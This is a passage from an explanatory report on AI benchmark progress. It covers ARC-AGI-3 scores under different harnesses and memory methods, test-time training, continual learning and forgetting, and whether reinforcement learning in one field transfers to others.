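A rough calculation shows how such practice could help. If designers drew on 200 mechanics and combined four in each game, there would be about 65 million possible combinations. A developer who generated 100,000 random games from the same mechanics would use each mechanic in about 2,000 games but cover less than 0.2% of the combinations. A model trained on those games would meet mostly new combinations in the test, made entirely of mechanics it had practised. It would be recombining, in the sense used earlier, rather than working out an unknown rule from nothing. This is only an illustration,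 because the real number of mechanics is unknown and the designers of the private games tried to use unusual ones.

Practice could also teach more general habits. A model that has played thousands of different games might learn to test one thing at a time, write down what it finds and abandon a rule when a prediction fails. These habits would be useful in games with mechanics it had not encountered. By Chollet's developer-aware standard, some of the credit would still belong to the people who built the training games, but the model would be better at learning unfamiliar rules.

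The evidence from Astra fits either account. Writing down explicit rules looks more like a general habit than recognition of a known game, and the private games cover a wide range of mechanics. But a model would also find it easier to write the rules down quickly if it had seen similar ones many times. Early experiments with hand-written strategies suggest that success on one game doesn't necessarily carry over to the next. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

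Counting Astra's exploratory moves on games with familiar and unfamiliar mechanics would help to show whether it mostly recognises mechanics from training or has learned how to explore. It should need many more moves on the unfamiliar games if it relies mostly on recognition, but only slightly more if it has learned how to explore.

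## Keeping and using what is learned during a task

An agent that learns what a key does on the first level of a game still needs to know it on the last level. A language model's parameters normally don't change while it works, so it can keep a discovery only in its context, the text it reads before writing each new token. After each reply, the model retains only what the harness puts into the next request.

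Every model has a maximum context length, and long tasks can exceed it. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each game frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history had room for at most 42 frames. NVIDIA (2026) describes an efficient agent that averaged 265 actions per public game, and every action produces at least one new frame. Even a model that played that well would no longer have the early levels in its history long before it finished.

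A larger context helps only up to a point. TNW reports that GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens, so reading 175,000 tokens costs up to $1.75 per move, though providers often charge less for text they have already processed. OpenAI also notes that a fuller context can slightly impair performance, and TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than its predecessor at long-context reasoning.

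### What a model can carry forward

| Method | What it stores | When the model uses it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written notes | Whatever the model chose to write down | At every step | The notes omit something important or record a wrong conclusion |
| Preserved reasoning | The model's earlier private reasoning | At every step | It takes up a lot of space and keeps old mistakes in view |
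| Summarised history | A short version of older context | At every step after the summary | Details that seemed unimportant disappear |
| External files | Logs, code, test results | Only when the model opens or searches them | The model doesn't look, or looks for the wrong thing |
| Changed weights | Adjustments learned from the task's examples | Always, without using any context | The model overfits or loses other abilities |

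A short note such as "The up key moves the blue block one cell" can save context space by replacing dozens of frames. But a note usually records a conclusion without the evidence for it, and the conclusion may be wrong. ARC Prize can see in its replays where a model dropped a correct hypothesis or held on to a wrong one. If the frames behind a wrong note have left the context, the model has to take more actions to discover the error.

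A model keeps some of that evidence if its earlier reasoning is preserved. OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply, and the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. OpenAI found that the model had to interpret the game again on every turn.

This seems to conflict with the running-sum experiment, where deleting earlier reasoning may have protected models from self-conditioning. But those models could recompute the total from the conversation. In an unfamiliar game, a model may have needed many actions to discover a rule, and it would need as many again to rediscover it if that reasoning were deleted.

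Summarising the history, which OpenAI calls compaction, frees space but loses information each time. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a given fact, the fact has about a 60% chance of surviving ten rounds (0.95¹⁰). A model is most likely to leave out a detail whose importance isn't yet clear, such as the colour of a wall that does nothing until level 5.

External storage can keep everything, but the model has to retrieve what it needs. One form of storage is a program that stays open throughout the task. The Duck, an entry by Tufa Labs that won the first milestone prize in the 2026 competition, turns the state of the game into Python variables. According to ARC Prize, a small open-source model then plays by writing and running code. The variables keep their values, so the model doesn't have to repeat them.

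### Astra with two kinds of memory

The clearest comparison of these methods comes from ARC Prize, which ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
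|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The best-known scores, 62.7% with only notes and 99.9% with the better memory, come from different effort levels. When both setups use the same level, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort, 45 at high and 60 at medium. It may widen at lower effort because a model with only its notes has to rebuild its understanding of the game before each move, which takes a lot of reasoning. With the better memory, scores ranged only from 98.4% to 99.9% across effort levels, and that variation may well be noise.

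Better memory also made the runs more efficient. ARC Prize found 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses. On these, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster, according to TNW.

This is strong evidence that memory matters, because the same organisation tested the same model on the same games. But the adapter both preserves private reasoning and changes how the rest of the history is handled, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. Astra's score of 96.7% using the adapter with reasoning turned off gives a hint. If Astra did little private reasoning in that run, there was little to preserve, and most of the benefit must have come from how the adapter handled the rest of the history.

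Memory alone isn't enough. OpenAI reports that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth. That score is still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. Astra scored nearly 100% on harder games with similar features, so it must also be much better at learning the rules or at using what it has kept. Part of Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol came from the change of harness, but much of the press coverage attributed all of it to the model by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

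### NVIDIA's AVO and the Duke harness

AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) is a coding agent that NVIDIA built for long unattended runs. NVIDIA first used it to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. In one run it worked for seven days, explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 versions of a kernel. The best version outperformed a leading alternative by up to 10.5%. AVO's memory keeps earlier versions, test results and accumulated reasoning, so the agent can continue its search instead of reconstructing it. A separate supervisor watches for repeated, unproductive attempts and can suggest a different strategy.

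In August 2026, NVIDIA reported that AVO had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 using Claude Opus 5, and compared this with about 30% for the model alone. But the 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) is a verified score on the semi-private games at high reasoning effort, while AVO played only the 25 public games, at a different effort setting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which suggests that the public games are easier and that a fair baseline for Opus 5 would probably be above 30%.

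NVIDIA ran the test itself with the official scorecard, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* explains that ARC Prize doesn't independently verify such scores except in extraordinary cases. A perfect score on the public games is also weak evidence of general ability, since anyone can study them in advance. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference from 30% to AVO and acknowledges that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

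Other systems that use the same model are a better comparison for AVO. VISTA, a harness that can run Opus 5 through the ordinary coding tool Claude Code, completed the same 183 levels in 7,542 actions, compared with AVO's 6,624. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports almost the same score with Opus 5 and another harness. If these self-reported results are right, AVO's design isn't essential, since Opus 5 can apparently complete the public games with any of several harnesses.

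A harness helps a weaker model less. Symbolica (2026) reports an unverified score of 36.08% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.6, against about 0.2% for the model alone. The relative gain is large and the run cost far less, but the agent completed only 7 of the 25 games.

The gains from the Duke harness were uneven. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. The Duke University harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but left it at 0% on another game, BP35. The TR87 result shows that the model could evidently read the grid and send valid actions, so its failure on that game without the harness had another cause.

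The 97.1% came from TR87, which isn't one of the three games that the researchers worked from. If the account in *ARC-AGI-3* is complete, the harness transferred very well to one new game and not at all to another. The paper nonetheless concludes that performance on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the 97.1% as coming from a known game.

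### Whether the gain belongs to the model

ARC Prize holds that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need outside help designed for the task. People arrive at the test centre with no knowledge of the games and still solve them. If engineers add strategies to a harness, the score partly measures the engineers' work. The foundation therefore initially planned to publish official scores from a minimal harness with the same prompt for every model.

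OpenAI replies that tests "rarely measure models in isolation". People also design minimal harnesses, and this one discarded reasoning that ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex normally keep. NVIDIA goes further and treats the ability to do long tasks as a property of the whole system.

The two sides have moved closer together. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a response in which Chollet rejected harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark. He acknowledged that different settings could make comparisons between companies less fair, but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

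Chollet's distinction seems sound. Preserved reasoning and compaction contain no information about the games, so Astra still had to discover every rule itself. It is reasonable to credit the model with the 99.9%, although the memory features helped make it possible. The 62.7% is a narrower measure of how well Astra plays when it has to decide what to write down. A strategy written by someone who has studied the games is different, because that person has already done some of the generalising.

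AVO is harder to classify. NVIDIA developed AVO's memory and supervisor for programming, which suggests they are general. But NVIDIA drew on VISTA to connect AVO to the games, and its engineers could see the public games. Running AVO unchanged on the semi-private games would show how much this mattered.

The distinction may matter less over time. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the most general ideas from harnesses will become part of commercial models. It notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a way for outsiders to prompt GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into o1.

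### Training the model during the task

All the methods so far, apart from the last row of the first table, leave the model's weights alone. In test-time training, the system continues to adjust the weights after it receives the task. A puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 comes with a few pairs of grids (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow the same rule. Starting from weights θ, the system repeatedly makes an update such as:

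θ ← θ − η ∇ Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for the first grid in a pair, L measures its error, and η sets the size of the update. After these updates, the system applies the adjusted model to the test grid.

Three pairs are very little data, so developers usually make more by transforming them. If they rotate every grid in a puzzle by 90 degrees, the new pairs still share a single rule. For example, a rule that moves objects down becomes one that moves them sideways. There are eight ways to rotate and reflect a grid and 10! ways to relabel its ten colours, which gives about 29 million versions of each puzzle. These versions aren't independent evidence, because if two rules both fit the three original pairs, transforming the rules in the same way as the pairs gives two rules that both fit the new pairs.

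Test-time training was the breakthrough of the 2024 competition, where it reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. NVIDIA's NVARC team also used it to win in 2025, scoring 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with a 4-billion-parameter model at $0.20 per task. Chollet and colleagues note that NVARC also trained on large amounts of generated puzzles, so test-time training was not the only reason for its score.

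Frontier models have since scored much higher. ARC Prize reports that Claude Opus 5, at maximum effort, scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, though on the semi-private tasks and without the competition's limits on computing power. A model with fixed weights can therefore do very well on these puzzles. This doesn't make test-time training obsolete, because it helped much smaller models, and nobody has published a comparable test of a frontier model with and without it.

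Some systems use no pretraining. CompressARC starts each puzzle with random weights and takes about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and improves its answer in up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Chollet and colleagues.

The main limitation of test-time training is that it needs examples with known answers. An open mathematical problem has none, but a game provides one with every move, since the agent can train itself to predict the next frame from the current frame and its action. StochasticGoose did a simpler version of this. However, these examples contain no information about the goal until the agent wins a level.

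### Remembering across tasks

A system that restores its original weights after each puzzle can't damage its other abilities, but it also carries nothing it learned into the next puzzle. Continual learning means keeping the changes and adding to them over many tasks. The main obstacle is forgetting, because the same weights serve many purposes and changing them for one task can damage the system's performance on others.

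Suppose a very small model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned, with both weights at 1, that the input (1, 1) should give 2. It then trains on a new example in which (1, 0) should give 3. Only w₁ affects the answer to this example, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model gets the new example right but now answers 4 to the old one, even though weights of 3 and −1 would have fitted both.

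The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. In this case, the model would then find the weights that fit both. This requires keeping the old data, which may be enormous, and choosing which parts to repeat. Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks:

loss = new loss + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates how much earlier tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method needs no old examples during the new training, but it can make learning the new task slower or less complete. In the small model, the penalty would hold w₁ between 1 and 3 and leave w₂ at 1, so neither answer would be exactly right.

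Forgetting also affects language models. Examples include the OMEGA model that got worse at some matrix problems after training on others, and the student that Men and colleagues trained with a mismatched teacher. Both went through ordinary training on many problems rather than learning from a single task, but a model that kept updating itself during use would face the same risk with less control over its data.

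SOAR, a runner-up for the 2025 competition's paper award, accumulates some of what it learns in a language model's weights. The model searches for programs that solve the puzzles, then trains on the record of its own searches, which should improve its later ones. According to Chollet and colleagues, this works without a set of human-written solutions. But the puzzles all have the same format, so improvement on them doesn't show that the model can learn a series of very different tasks without forgetting earlier ones.

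A system can also improve its harness without changing the model's weights. *Continual Harness* (Karten) tests a self-improving agent of this kind on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. Lessons in a harness are easy to read, correct or delete, and adding one can't overwrite the model's existing knowledge. But the model can use them only through its context, so a growing collection of lessons eventually reaches the same limit as a long history. A lesson from one game can also mislead the model in another. For example, an agent that has learned to avoid red squares may never find out that a red square is the goal in the next game.

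## Whether training in one field improves performance in others

Training a model in one field may not improve its performance in others. Developers have used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly on mathematics and code, because much of the other work people care about, such as giving legal advice or choosing a research project, can't be checked automatically. Unless practice at mathematics makes a model reason better about everything, developers have to find suitable training tasks for each field separately.

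### Two views of where progress comes from

Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize* that training in one field should improve performance in others. He wrote it in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. In his view, the benefits of working step by step, such as having somewhere to keep intermediate results, apply in any subject. Training on mathematics and code also teaches a model to spend more computation on harder problems, which should help in any field. Lambert expected the largest gains in fields where a program can check the answers.

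Lambert's evidence was early and indirect. R1 was doing very well on unrelated tests, including a leaderboard for creative writing and humour. But DeepSeek had also trained the released model on writing and other general tasks, so these results don't isolate the effect of training on mathematics and code. Lambert also cited OpenAI's work on deliberative alignment, in which reasoning models learn to apply safety policies and a language model judges how well they do it. This suggests that the training method can work without exact answers, but not that practice at mathematics improves decisions about safety, because those models practised on safety directly.

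The opposing view is that models get better at what developers put into the training data and not much else. Users can mistake this for general improvement because developers keep adding fields. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* quotes Steve Newman, who asks how far one can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution". This approach may go very far, since a model that had practised thousands of kinds of task would be very useful, but its developer would have to pay for each kind.

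ARC Prize (2025) proposes two conditions under which reasoning models can reliably automate a type of task. The underlying model must know enough about the field, and the task must provide feedback that a program can verify. ARC Prize finds the first condition strange because it believes human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in this way. This contrast seems overstated, since a brilliant mathematician with no medical training would also be bad at diagnosis. The more important difference is probably that the mathematician could learn medicine.

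The conditions fit much of what has happened since, including the contrast between formally checked mathematics and open-ended research. But researchers can't tell from a list of fields where models do well whether training in one field helped with another. To find out, they have to train a model on one field and test it on the others.

### Training on one field and testing on others

In *Breaking Barriers*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open-weight models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", the paper's term for medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

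Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside the fields they were trained in, but eight also got worse inside them. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points on mathematics and 4.8 on code. Models trained only on code gained 9.5 points on code and 15.4 on mathematics. Models trained on either or both lost 0.3 points on knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between fields with similar patterns of reasoning, such as mathematics and code, but not from those to less structured fields such as law.

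The code figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they match the average of only three models, whose gains on code were 30.1, 4.6 and −6.3 points. The 7-billion-parameter model with the largest gain solved 0.5% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, before reinforcement learning and 76.8% afterwards. A smaller base model from the same family solved 67.3%, so the larger one could surely program already. It was probably giving answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read, and training fixed that.

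The paper also reports that training on knowledge-intensive fields raised mathematics scores by 21.4 points. That gain is hard to reconcile with the paper's detailed results, in which both finance-trained models lost accuracy on most of the mathematics tests.

The second part of the study is better controlled. The researchers took one 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and trained three copies with GRPO on 40,000 problems each. One copy was trained only on mathematics, one only on code and one only on knowledge-intensive problems. These are some of the scores.

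| Test | Before | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.7% | 78.9% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 47.4% | 51.4% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 26.1% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 22.1% |
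| FinBench (finance) | 52.0% | 44.7% | 47.2% | 41.4% |

Training on mathematics helped with code, but training on code didn't help with mathematics overall. Training on knowledge-intensive problems significantly improved performance on mathematics. No copy improved significantly across its unfamiliar fields taken together, and the copies trained on mathematics and code got significantly worse.

The losses on knowledge-intensive tests come mostly from finance and medical exams. Law scores barely changed, and medical research scores rose for every copy. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems lost the most in finance, so differences between the training and test fields can't fully explain the losses.

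Differences of a few points on one test also mean little here. The researchers trained a second copy on mathematics for longer, but also tested it after one pass through the data, when it should have been equivalent to the first copy. The first copy scored 23.3% on MedQA and 87.1% on the MATH-500 benchmark, while the second scored 30.8% and 72.6%. The starting model had scored 26.1% and 84.2%, so on each test one copy improved and the other got worse.

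The longer run does show a consistent trend. Between 100 and 1,200 training steps, the average gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 to 4.7 points, while the average loss elsewhere grew from 0.3 to 1.5 points. With a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B, training on mathematics raised scores by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. Hu and colleagues stress that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar fields was about five points for both starting models. But Llama's small gain elsewhere counts against the idea that this kind of training always harms performance outside its field.

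The results also count against a simple version of the opposing view. The researchers trained another copy of the model on equal numbers of problems from all three fields, and it gained 1.9 points on code but lost 3.6 on mathematics and 2.2 on knowledge. Training on a field therefore doesn't guarantee improvement in it, at least for a small model and about 13,000 problems per field.

To test their explanation, Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 of the benchmark problems. GPT-4o then labelled each step of its reasoning as planning, carrying out an operation, checking and so on. They compared the mix of steps in two fields using the Jeffreys divergence:

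J = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of steps of type i in the two fields, and J is zero if the mixes are identical. J was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-intensive problems, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-intensive problems. This fits the idea that mathematics and code have more in common with each other than either has with knowledge-intensive problems. But J is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training on mathematics helped with code when training on code didn't help with mathematics.

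### From office work to software

A larger experiment is more encouraging. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 long office tasks. The tasks involved spreadsheets, calendars, web browsing and other tools, and a successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool calls. None of them was a software engineering task.

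The base model rarely succeeded, so the researchers first had it imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, using a program to check how many of each task's requirements the final result met.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks | Office work like that in training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
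| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Helping users while operating tools | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Resolving issues in software projects | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Work on the command line | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The training data contained no tasks or scoring programs from the outside benchmarks. The researchers also didn't use scores on those benchmarks to design the reward, decide when to stop training, or choose which version of the model to report, so they couldn't pick the version that happened to do best. Toolathlon is a partial exception because the training tasks reused some of its tools, and its leaderboard influenced the choice of base model and teacher.

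Mehta and colleagues compared 731 pairs of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro. The 5.8% gain amounts to about 42 extra tasks, which is more than chance would usually produce on a test of that size. But they trained only one model, so nobody knows how much the result would vary if they repeated the training.

The office work also overlapped with programming, because some of the tasks used terminals and the command language bash. Kimi K2.6 can program too, and the model may have picked up some of Kimi's working habits by imitating it. The researchers didn't test the two stages separately. They work for Surge AI, which built the tasks and sells such training data, so the company benefits if customers believe that the data teach general abilities.

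The model's behaviour changed along with its scores. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. It looked things up about as often as before but retrieved less information it had already seen. The average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. Adding fewer lines isn't always better, but together these changes suggest more careful work.

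Surge AI attributes the transfer to what it calls the goal loop, in which an agent sets a goal, acts, observes the result, updates its picture of the situation and compares that with the goal. In one software task, the model had to preserve certain control characters. Before training, it did so at first, then undid its work to satisfy an outdated test. After training, it recognised that the test was outdated. Before training, the model also made a similar mistake in a scheduling task. It noticed that a first-year course broke the rules, then chose it anyway while fixing another problem.

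These examples are less convincing than the overall figures, because Mehta and colleagues focused on tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards. In such cases, the trained model will nearly always seem to have behaved more sensibly. The model may also have learned some of its persistence directly from the reward, since a low-scoring attempt could still receive up to 0.40 out of 1 for making tool calls, using several different tools and finishing normally. But no part of the reward was specifically for running software tests, so that habit is better evidence of transfer.

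### What can carry over

Some of what a model learns is useful in almost every field, such as dividing a task into parts, checking results, using tools and trying again after a failure. Other knowledge is specific to one field. Practice with spreadsheets, for example, will not teach a model which drugs interact dangerously or a specialised technique for solving equations.

A small gain in one field after training in another doesn't prove that working habits failed to transfer, because the model may lack the facts and methods that most of the tasks require. Suppose the training raises its success rate from 60% to 80% on tasks for which it has the necessary knowledge, and it fails all the others. If it has the knowledge for 90% of tasks, its score rises from 54% to 72%. If it has the knowledge for only 20%, its score rises from 12% to 16%.

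This could partly explain why Mehta and colleagues found more transfer than Hu and colleagues, since a model with 122 billion parameters stores far more knowledge than one with 1.5 billion. On MedQA, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the ICLR study scored 26%, while a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from the same source scored 78%. The same explanation would also fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that the effects of reinforcement learning spread to a second setting only after enough exposure in pretraining (1% of the data in their case). However, Hu and colleagues found no sign that larger models transfer better. Their 1.5-billion-parameter coding model gained 4.0 points outside its field, while the 14-billion-parameter version lost 5.7.

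In one of their experiments, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 20.1% to 53.5% on MedQA after training only on mathematics. This comes close to separating habits from knowledge, because mathematics problems contain almost no medicine. The model must have become better at using what it already knew, though it may only have learned to state its final answer clearly, which would be a much less interesting kind of transfer. Its score on MBPP fell from 56.1% to 39.5%.

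Neither study measured what the models knew before training and then tested whether they used that knowledge better afterwards. Mehta and colleagues provide the better evidence that habits transfer, because they report changes in behaviour as well as scores. Their result still doesn't show that training on tasks that can be checked exactly improves performance on tasks that can't, since programs scored the software benchmarks too.

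### Why scores on different tests rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found that current ways of reporting scores underestimate how strongly benchmarks are related.

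Epoch AI also used principal component analysis to look for a common factor behind the scores. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum that accounts for the most of what remains. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were positive and fairly similar for tests of science, mathematics, programming and games, so Epoch AI calls it general capability.

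The estimate of half may be somewhat too high, because many models had no scores on some tests. Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which tends to make the results look more alike than they are. But the correlations between benchmarks are strong enough that this step alone is very unlikely to explain the common factor.

Models' scores on different benchmarks could be correlated for two reasons. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

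Scores on two unrelated abilities can be strongly correlated across models if developers improve both every year. For example, suppose models average 20 on both tests in the first year, 50 in the second and 80 in the third. Within each year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, and a model's score on one test doesn't help predict its score on the other. With equal numbers of models from each year, the variance between years is 600 and the variance within a year is 100, so the correlation across all the models is 600/700, or about 0.86. This is higher than Epoch AI's median, even though neither ability transfers to the other.

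Epoch AI acknowledges that release dates and the amount of computation used in training inflate the correlations. Some benchmarks include models released years apart, which almost any test would rank in the same order. Comparing models released at about the same time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a company with more money can prepare its model better for every test.

Models score high on the second component if they are good at acting as agents but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If one ability determined performance in every field, the work on coding agents should have improved their mathematics too. Epoch AI treats this as only weak evidence for the contingent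 world, because the component is barely distinguishable from noise. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

A more direct test would take a benchmark of an unusual ability that no developer had trained for and check whether scores rise with general capability. Epoch AI points out that this is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't tell which abilities are unusual for a model. Researchers may also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which leading models do badly, which would make transfer look rarer than it is.
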